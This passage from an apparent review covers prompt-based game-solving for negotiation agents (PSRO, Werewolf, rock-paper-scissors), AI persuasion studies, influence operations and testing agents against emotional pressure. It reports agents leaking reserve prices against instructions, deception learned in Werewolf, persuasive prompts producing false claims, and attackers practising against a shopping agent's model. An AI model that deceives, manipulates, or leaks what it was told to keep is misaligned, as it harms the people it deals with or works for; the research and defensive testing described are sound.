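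These experiments test the models' ordinary wording, because no one told the house sellers to be angry or charming. That makes them a weaker test of tone than experiments that instruct models to adopt one. Two of the models also settled at the seller's limit under both conditions, so wording could not have pushed the price lower. Some sellers revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions, which is a risk of conversation that has little to do with tone.

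Even so, the counterpart's words moved a strong model's share of the surplus by only a few points, while in the emotion experiments a single emotion in the buyer's own prompt cut its deal rate from 29% to below 1%. That buyer also decided whether to refuse. The difference is probably because tone prompts act mainly on the model that receives them, by changing what it offers, accepts and rejects. If so, an offer prompt could produce many of the same changes more directly, and the prompt's writer could then choose the tone for whatever small effect it has on the other side.

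## Finding instructions that nobody listed

Every equilibrium described so far is among instructions that a researcher thought of in advance. A player might still gain by switching to an instruction that isn't on the list.

In the two-tone game, players who are each calm half the time and assertive half the time earn 2 on average, and NashConv is 0. Suppose an enthusiastic tone would earn 3 against a calm opponent and 2 against an assertive one. It would average 2.5 against either of these players, so each could gain 0.5 by switching to it. NashConv would rise to 1 with the players' strategies unchanged, because the test now includes a third tone.

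*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compares six pricing strategies generated by GPT-5-mini and finds two equilibria, but it claims only that collusion can be stable "within the selected strategy set".

### Growing the list

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that adds strategies to a game as it solves it. In the usual version, each new strategy is a neural network that has trained against the current opponents. Gemp and colleagues replaced the networks with prompts:

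1. Start with a short list of instructions for each player. Play out every pairing and put the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each instruction a probability.
3. Ask a language model to propose new instructions.
4. Test each proposal against an opponent who draws instructions from the current equilibrium.
5. Add the best one to the player's list and fill in its payoffs against everything on the other list.
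6. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the best instruction for every player is already listed.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this version keeps the same instruction for a whole dialogue. That makes the table small, but the players can no longer choose again at every turn.

The loop can also stop too early, because the model may fail to propose a better instruction even when one exists. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies the same loop to strategies that a language model writes, and its proposal step also needs to return only a good strategy, not a provably best one.

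The simplest way to get proposals is to ask the model for a fixed number of instructions that aren't on the list, test them all and keep the best. Gemp and colleagues call this the "shotgun" rule and used it in their experiments. The model has to guess because it isn't told how earlier instructions performed.

A more informed rule shows the model the existing instructions, ranked from worst to best, and asks it to continue the ranking. With invented scores, the prompt might look like this:

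```
Tones, from lowest to highest score:
submissive 1.4
calm 2.0
assertive 2.0
Continue the list with three new tones.
```

If firmer tones have been scoring higher, the model may detect the pattern and generate an even firmer one. Gemp and colleagues also describe a rule for generating new categories of instruction, so the search could move from tone to letter length, for example.

### One round with numbers

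In the earlier two-tone game, with the shotgun rule and three proposals, the current equilibrium is half calm and half assertive, and it earns 2.

| Proposal | Against calm | Against assertive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Apologetic | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Enthusiastic | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Only enthusiastic beats 2, so it joins both players' lists. The program then fills in the missing pairings. Each cell shows the payoff of the player in the row:

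| | Calm | Assertive | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Assertive | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Enthusiastic | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the new equilibrium where both players use the same mix, each is assertive one third of the time and enthusiastic two thirds of the time. Against that mix, a player earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 by being assertive, 2 by being enthusiastic, and only 1.67 by being calm, so neither player chooses calm.

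A player using the enthusiastic tone earned 2.5 against the old mix, but once both players can use it, each earns 2, as before. They would earn 3 each if both stayed calm. That pair of tones also has the largest product of gains in the table, so it is the Nash bargaining solution. It isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by turning assertive.

### The fruit-trading run

Gemp and colleagues got a similar result on the fruit game. They started with the tones calm, assertive, submissive and "any", and solved each table with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory that raises the probability of instructions that earn more than average. Submissive was the most likely tone at the first equilibrium. They suggest that it may exploit the other model by appealing to a sense of responsibility or fairness. That explanation is doubtful, because their classifier recognized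 only 17% of submissive letters as submissive.

The loop then added angry, relaxed and enthusiastic, in that order. Angry was the best proposal against a mix in which submissive was the most common tone, so its success is weak evidence of how anger does against a firm opponent. By the end, assertive, angry and enthusiastic had most of the probability. Relaxed had been the best proposal in its own round but did not become one of the main tones.

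When Gemp and colleagues solved the same tables for the Nash bargaining solution, the final answer was to be calm. They suggest that both players may get more in total by staying calm. If so, each player has a reason to apply pressure even though it leaves them both worse off. A company that runs both agents could instruct them to be calm, but someone who controls only Bob would be relying on Suzy not to take advantage.

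This is a single illustrative run on PaLM 2, and Gemp and colleagues don't report the payoffs, so readers can't tell how much the players lost by not being calm. Their bargaining calculation also sets the value of "no deal" just below each player's worst possible payoff, although "no deal" is worth 0 in this game. That choice can change the answer. In the trade of one banana for some kiwis, the product of gains is 14 for four kiwis and 12 for three when gains are measured from 0. If Bob's gains are instead measured from −2, his worst payoff in that table, both products are 18.

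The conflict between individual and joint gain may not be general either. The equilibrium and the bargaining solution roughly agreed in a second run, which used the scheduling game with tones as the actions. In that run, the submissive tone again led at first, but a mix of assertive and happy tones dominated at the end.

### Writing styles, statements, moves and programs

Later researchers kept the idea of a growing list but changed what goes on it. Li and colleagues stayed closest to the original. In one of their games, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, and a company decides whom to hire. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every student hired.

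An honest professor gets a third of the students hired. If the professor also recommends slightly under half of the weak students, most recommended students are still strong, so the company does best by hiring them all. Nearly two thirds of the students then get jobs, and the company's gain falls almost to zero.

An action in this game is an instruction about writing style that pairs a category, such as "tone", with a value, such as "positive". The program generates eight proposals at a time from a prompt that contains the ten best so far. In a simplified version of the game that reduced every letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend", exploitability, the amount that players could gain by deviating, fell to about 0.1 over ten rounds. The true figure may be higher, because this one leaves out any profitable deviations that the search did not find.

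For repeated dealings, Li and colleagues put a small program on the list instead of a fixed instruction. The program reads the history and writes the next prompt, so the agent can again change style along the way. The professor's agent did worse in this version, where the company remembered earlier letters and could retaliate against lies.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, built their list of actions from the model's own statements. In Werewolf, two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The researchers recorded 1,000 games, grouped the statements by meaning, and treated each group as one action. They used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to work out when to use each action, and fine-tuned the model towards the statements that the solution favoured.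 They then repeated the process with one more group.

In the first round, werewolves gave themselves away in one group of their statements. That group later disappeared, and a new one emerged in which werewolves posed as the Seer, a player who can check identities, and announced made-up findings. Over three rounds, the win rate against the final version of the agent rose from 54% to 73% for werewolves and from 18% to 27% for villagers. Against the same opponent, an agent with 13 hand-written actions won 66% of games as werewolves and 21% as villagers.

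The final werewolves had only five groups of actions, so the source of the actions may matter more than their number. But the lead over the hand-written list is smaller than the margins of error. Fine-tuning also changed the model at each round, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer list alone.

*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) removed the conversation and made the action an ordinary game move. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players divide their troops among battlefields, and each possible division is an action. The paper's version of PSRO prompts Llama 2 to respond to strategies drawn from the current equilibrium and adds the most common response, without checking that it has the highest payoff. The resulting strategies beat the unaided model at Blotto but only tied with it in an auction game.

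Their Blotto run also shows a danger of shortening the list. Exploitability fell steadily until about round 16, then rose quickly once the researchers began replacing old strategies to save computation. A strategy that looks useless now may still be stopping an opponent from returning to an old trick. Li and colleagues likewise got much worse results when they kept very few prompts, though keeping 10 to 15 was enough.

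Kempinski and colleagues prove that a version of their loop always reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite and the model has some chance of proposing each strategy. The proof works because the list eventually contains every strategy in the game. It therefore has little practical use in negotiation, where there are far too many possible instructions to list.

In Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the action is a program that plays the whole game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the programs, and a person can read them to see how they work. The researchers tested the results on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 existing programs:

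| How the strategies came about | Average score per match | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| Gemini, with descriptions of opponents | 130 | 67 |
| Gemini, with opponents' code and repeated revision | 160 | 38 |
| Standard PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |

Describing the opponents hardly changed the average but cut the worst loss by almost 90%. This supports the central idea of PSRO, that new strategies should respond to the current ones. A search for tones could use this idea too, since the shotgun rule gives the model no information about the mix its proposals will face. However, neither rock-paper-scissors nor the poker game that Hennes and colleagues also tested involves negotiation, so the size of the benefit may differ there.

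### The cost of a longer list

Gemp and colleagues warn that their dialogue games require an extremely large amount of computation. Seven instructions per player make 49 pairings. Each pairing needs 100 four-message dialogues, plus one call to score each dialogue, so the program calls a model 24,500 times for a single trade. Testing ten proposed instructions in the same way takes another 5,000 calls per player per round.

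Still, this takes fewer calls than solving the full tree. With seven instructions and two letters for each, a four-message tree needs about 80,000 calls, including the scoring. The table also grows more slowly than the tree. With twenty instructions per player, the table would take 200,000 calls and the tree more than five million. The number of calls is a reason to keep the list short, but not to prefer a hand-written one.

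### Lucky prompts

Scoring errors are a harder problem than cost, since they can create false gains here, as in a solved tree. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the program tests ten proposals in 25 dialogues each. If all ten are exactly as good as the current equilibrium, the highest-scoring one will still appear about 0.09 better. Reducing this false gain to 0.01 would take about 2,100 dialogues per proposal.

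Gemp and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the payoff table after each addition. If it uses new dialogues, a prompt that scored well by chance will usually lose its apparent advantage and do little harm beyond lengthening the list. The ranked rule is more vulnerable to chance scores, because the model may fit a pattern to them and propose similar prompts.

*MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that win text games, including negotiation games. A prompt that wins three games out of three may just be lucky, so it ranks each prompt by its estimated skill minus the uncertainty of that estimate. A prompt with a skill of 30 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 24, and ranks below one with a skill of 27 and an uncertainty of 2, which scores 25.

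With 2,000 practice games, Xie and colleagues' method raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate in a simple negotiation game from 31% to 55%. Its results also varied less across repeated searches than those of other prompt optimization methods. They attribute most of the improvement to a memory of lessons from earlier games, so the cautious ranking can't explain all of it. They look for prompts that win rather than for an equilibrium, so their results don't show that the prompts would be stable against an opponent who adapted.

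### Prompts that fit one opponent

PSRO tests a proposed instruction against many others, but in the fruit game PaLM 2 wrote every letter for both sides. So a tone that works on PaLM 2 when it is prompted to use four different tones may fail on another model.

This may happen because the model that follows the instruction interprets it differently, or because the model that reads the letter reacts differently. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests what happens when the model that follows the prompt changes, using prompts optimized on one model for solving chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers to another model, 31 improved the new model's results and 16 made them worse.

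The evidence is less encouraging when the opposing model changes. Long and colleagues' debt negotiator saw its deal rate fall from 90% to 25% when it negotiated with a much smaller model.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* proves that in two common negotiation games, no strategy is best against every opponent, so no search can find one. For example, if one seller agrees only when the buyer's message contains a certain phrase, and another agrees only when it doesn't, no message works on both. The researchers also played seven prompts against each other, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fairness valuing", and none was consistently the best.

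Fitting an agent to known opponents can still help. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a rule-based agent for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The agent bases its demands on how earlier players scored in the same game and uses equilibrium calculations to keep those demands within limits. In replays, this rule added 274 to 330 points to the agent's bargaining rating. The approach works as long as future opponents resemble past ones.

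An agent that will meet unfamiliar opponents needs more varied practice. Hennes and colleagues found that Gemini generally wrote better programs when it saw the top five opponents than when it saw only those above a minimum probability in the equilibrium. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program. Selecting opponents by minimum probability may therefore show Gemini just one opponent and lead it to write a program that works against little else. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a model to improve PSRO itself, allows one mix of opponents for practice and a different one for evaluation.

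For the fruit game, the practice mix could pair each of Suzy's tones with several language models, and the final test could use a model not used in the search. Xie and colleagues tested on new models in this way, developing their prompts in games against GPT-4o-mini and measuring the 55% win rate against three other models.

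## Use in influence operations

A method that gets Bob a better price for his banana might also help someone secretly change voters' minds. That would make it a dual-use technology, one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated attempt to shift what a target audience believes or does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds that the people behind such an operation hide who they are or what they want.

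### Persuasion, manipulation and hard bargaining

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by creating a false impression or exploiting guilt. In hard bargaining, one side pushes for its own advantage, but the other side knows their interests conflict and can walk away.

Some tactics are hard to classify as either hard bargaining or manipulation. Suppose a sales agent would accept $30 for a lamp but writes that it is disappointed by an offer of $45. The message misleads because the buyer may conclude that $45 is close to the agent's limit. But buyers expect sellers to act reluctant, and this buyer can check other prices, so the tactic is closer to hard bargaining. It would be manipulation if the agent posed as a person who will lose a job without the sale, because the buyer would be responding to the troubles of someone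 who does not exist.

An influence operation can consist of true statements. A political party that uses a labelled chatbot to argue from accurate facts is persuading people, but a foreign agency that posts the same facts through a hundred invented residents is running an influence operation, because readers can't tell that the posts have one source.

Manipulation is hard to measure separately from fair persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines manipulation partly by unfair or hidden influence, but its tests count any change of opinion in the intended direction, whether the person was tricked or convinced by a good argument.

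### The argument for concern

The concern about action prompts rests on five premises:

1. The method needs only a list of instructions and a score.
2. The score can be a change of belief instead of a good deal.
3. A language model can stand in for the target during the search.
4. Instructions that work on the stand-in also work on people.
5. The result is better than what operators already have.

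The list and the score are easy to replace. In the debate game of Gemp and colleagues, the payoff is already a judge's verdict on the arguments. The operator also doesn't need to retrain a model. The TACTIC agent that Kong and colleagues built for trade talks improved over repeated runs without changes to its language model, because it stored its lessons separately. A developer that monitored only fine-tuning would miss this kind of improvement.

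A solver such as CFR needs to return to the same point in a conversation and try a different instruction. This works on Suzy because she is a language model, but a person would remember the earlier message. An operator would therefore have to try each instruction on different people or use a simulated target.

Testing instructions on people takes many conversations. Suppose opinions after a conversation vary with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two tones, an operator would need about 1,570 conversations for each tone. This assumes the tone stays the same throughout each conversation. If it can change at every turn, there are far more combinations to test.

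### Scoring a change of belief

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 UK adults talked with language models that tried to change their views on one of 707 political issues. The experiment used belief change as the score, with participants rating their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

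The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. For two open Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

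All the drafts in a conversation followed the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing among drafts written to different prompts would probably work better. That would be close to choosing an action prompt at each turn. So the second premise holds, at least in a survey. A covert operator would have more trouble, because strangers online don't rate their beliefs before and after a conversation. They would have to rely on replies and likes, which may reflect entertainment or anger more than changed minds.

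### Simulated voters and real ones

Shanghai AI Lab ran nearly the same persuasion test on people and on a language model. The 8,913 human participants each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastics. They rated their support from 1 to 10 before and after talking with a model that posed as a helpful assistant but always argued against their initial view. In the simulated version, OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter, with starting opinions drawn from those of the human participants.

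The table shows how often each persuading model moved the voter in the intended direction.

| Persuading model | People | o4-mini as voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
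| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The simulated voter was easier to persuade than people were, so success rates in simulation are too high. Shanghai AI Lab sees a similar trend in the two sets of results, but the correlation between their rankings of the persuaders, calculated here from the table, is only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter and eighth with people. It beat o4-mini by 35 percentage points in simulation, so an operator relying on those results would have chosen GPT-4o, although o4-mini did 11 points better with people.

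The human figures are probably too high as well, because the test had no control group. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and this would count as success here. The share of conversations in which people moved the wrong way ranged from about 15% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 28% with Qwen.

These tests compare models rather than instructions. No published experiment seems to have found a tone policy using simulated targets and then tested it on people. Gemp and colleagues themselves consider it debatable whether language models are realistic enough to support conclusions about real interactions. There is therefore little evidence that gains in simulation carry over to people.

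### Facts persuaded better than rhetoric

Experiments on people also suggest that steering a model toward facts and evidence persuades more than steering its tone. In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model a basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") or one that added a strategy, such as storytelling. The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, a technique based on listening and sharing experiences.

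In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested short conversations between voters and chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts ballot measure. For the US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes, as Bailey and Torres report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

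The researchers had told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based. This prompt sets both a tone and a style of argument, so the result doesn't show how much the tone contributed. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the 2025 one by Hackenburg and colleagues, attributes the persuasion to the number of factual claims. He adds that the claims may be false or leave out important facts.

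More persuasive prompts can make a model less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the chatbots in the election experiments gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions.

Choosing a new instruction at each turn is useful only if adapting to the listener helps, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but that giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

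Models may also use a persuasive tone without a tone prompt. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, asked three language models to answer posts from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Crowdworkers judged the models' replies more likely than human replies to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases, even though the human replies had changed it. The crowdworkers were judging how someone else would react, so the study did not measure whether the models' replies changed anyone's opinion, and the models are old. But if expressing trust does help to persuade people, a tone prompt may add little.

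### What operators already have

An operator could use people or a model with one good prompt instead of a solver. A model already has a large advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with several groups of human persuaders and paid bonuses of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most groups. The effects are in points on the same 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat.

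| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made a model write at human speed and length. It then took about 92 seconds to write 55 words, whereas before it had written 294 almost instantly. Its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

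In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed canvassers from a fundraising firm at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those asked by the model gave an average of 21 pence more, and those asked by the canvassers gave 7 pence more.

A model with one well-chosen prompt is already a strong persuader, and there is no evidence yet that a solver would improve it much. Reaching more people may also be easier than improving each conversation. Switching from the basic prompt to the facts prompt increases the total effect as much as holding 27% more conversations with the basic prompt.

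The effects also fade. About a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted for more than a month. When the 2026 researchers contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation, whereas a stranger online could ignore the first message.

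### Documented operations

The operations that OpenAI has exposed relied mostly on other methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

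However, they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Antoniuk reports that they also posted AI-written comments on social media, which attracted little attention. The Russian campaign, which relied heavily on unwitting people and a false institution, had a wider impact. Some of its claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, and OpenAI rated it Category 5 for impact, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

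In June 2026, OpenAI reported on accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes the result as "basically nothing".

The closest documented case to a steered conversation is a fraud reported in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), in which a fake dating agency used an automated chatbot, along with manual prompts, to lure young men in Indonesia. Unlike most targets of political messages, people who think they are dating have a reason to keep replying.

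These cases don't rule out more advanced methods, because OpenAI sees only what operators do with its own models, and operators may use other models for conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

### Warnings from the researchers

Gemp and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that strategic agents can exploit others. They also describe harms that don't require a malicious operator. They cite driving experiments in which people stopped returning favours once they could leave coordination to an AI assistant, and they ask whether models more assertive than the average person would make people more assertive too.

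Kong and colleagues warn that better persuasion and bargaining methods could be misused in economic or diplomatic negotiations. A government could openly use such an agent to exploit a weaker negotiator, though this would not be an influence operation because the other side would know whom it was dealing with. As a precaution, they present TradeWar as a research testbed with invented countries. That may stop readers from treating its results as policy advice, but the code is public and anyone can adapt it.

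Exploitation seems most plausible when the target is a language model. An attacker who knows which model a shopping agent runs on can practise against that model, so the simulated target differs little from the real one. The attacker can also replay a conversation as often as needed and score each attempt exactly by its final price.

### Safeguards and their limits

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Such a label may not make them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosing a bias may have more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive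 when people thought it was politically biased. A useful label would therefore name the sponsor and its aim, but influence operations hide both.

Action prompts are easier to audit than a model's weights, because a program can record which instruction it used at each turn. The log should also include the score the solver was maximizing, to show whether the program chose a harmless-seeming instruction such as "Use a calm tone" because it changed the most votes. Logs can help a regulator or a company check a legitimate sales agent, but covert operators won't keep them for inspectors.

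A company could remove anger, guilt and feigned distress from the tones its agent may use. This would prevent some manipulation of customers, but the most persuasive prompt in the political experiments asked for facts and evidence, which any list of permitted styles would include. A rule against false claims would address that problem better, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to check the claims, and listeners are poor at spotting false ones. In the 2026 experiments, how much people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

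AI companies can refuse requests and ban accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. That request stated its purpose, but a request for one friendly message doesn't, so a developer has to look for patterns across many conversations. Developers also can't ban anyone from running an open model on their own computer, and the small Llama model's results show that such a model can be persuasive.

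Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An agent that feigns disappointment to get $5 more for a lamp would probably not meet the harm condition, but one that frightens a debtor into a ruinous repayment plan might. It is less clear how a court would assess the harm of a small shift in someone's political opinion. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and foreign intelligence services are unlikely to comply with it.

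### Testing agents against emotional pressure

The same search can help to protect an agent. Gemp and colleagues hope that simulations will show how to constrain strategic agents, and a company could apply the idea to its own buying agent before letting it spend money:

1. Let the agent bargain with a seller that receives no tone prompt, and record the average price.
2. Keep the agent fixed and let a solver choose the seller's tones, with the aim of raising the price.
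3. Let the search add new tones to the list.
4. Repeat the negotiations with the best tones found, using new products and a different model as the seller.

If the agent pays $50 on average in the first step and $54 in the last, the pressure costs the agent's owner $4 per purchase. The company should compare the last step with negotiations that use no tone prompts but have the same products and seller model, since a change in either could affect the price. It could also keep the seller's offers fixed and vary only the tone, to find out whether the agent is reacting to the words. A remedy might then be to let a program set the agent's price limit, so that no message can change it.

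A good result shows only that the search found no effective pressure. An attacker with more computing power or a different list might still find some. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent's model, because a new model may respond to different tones.
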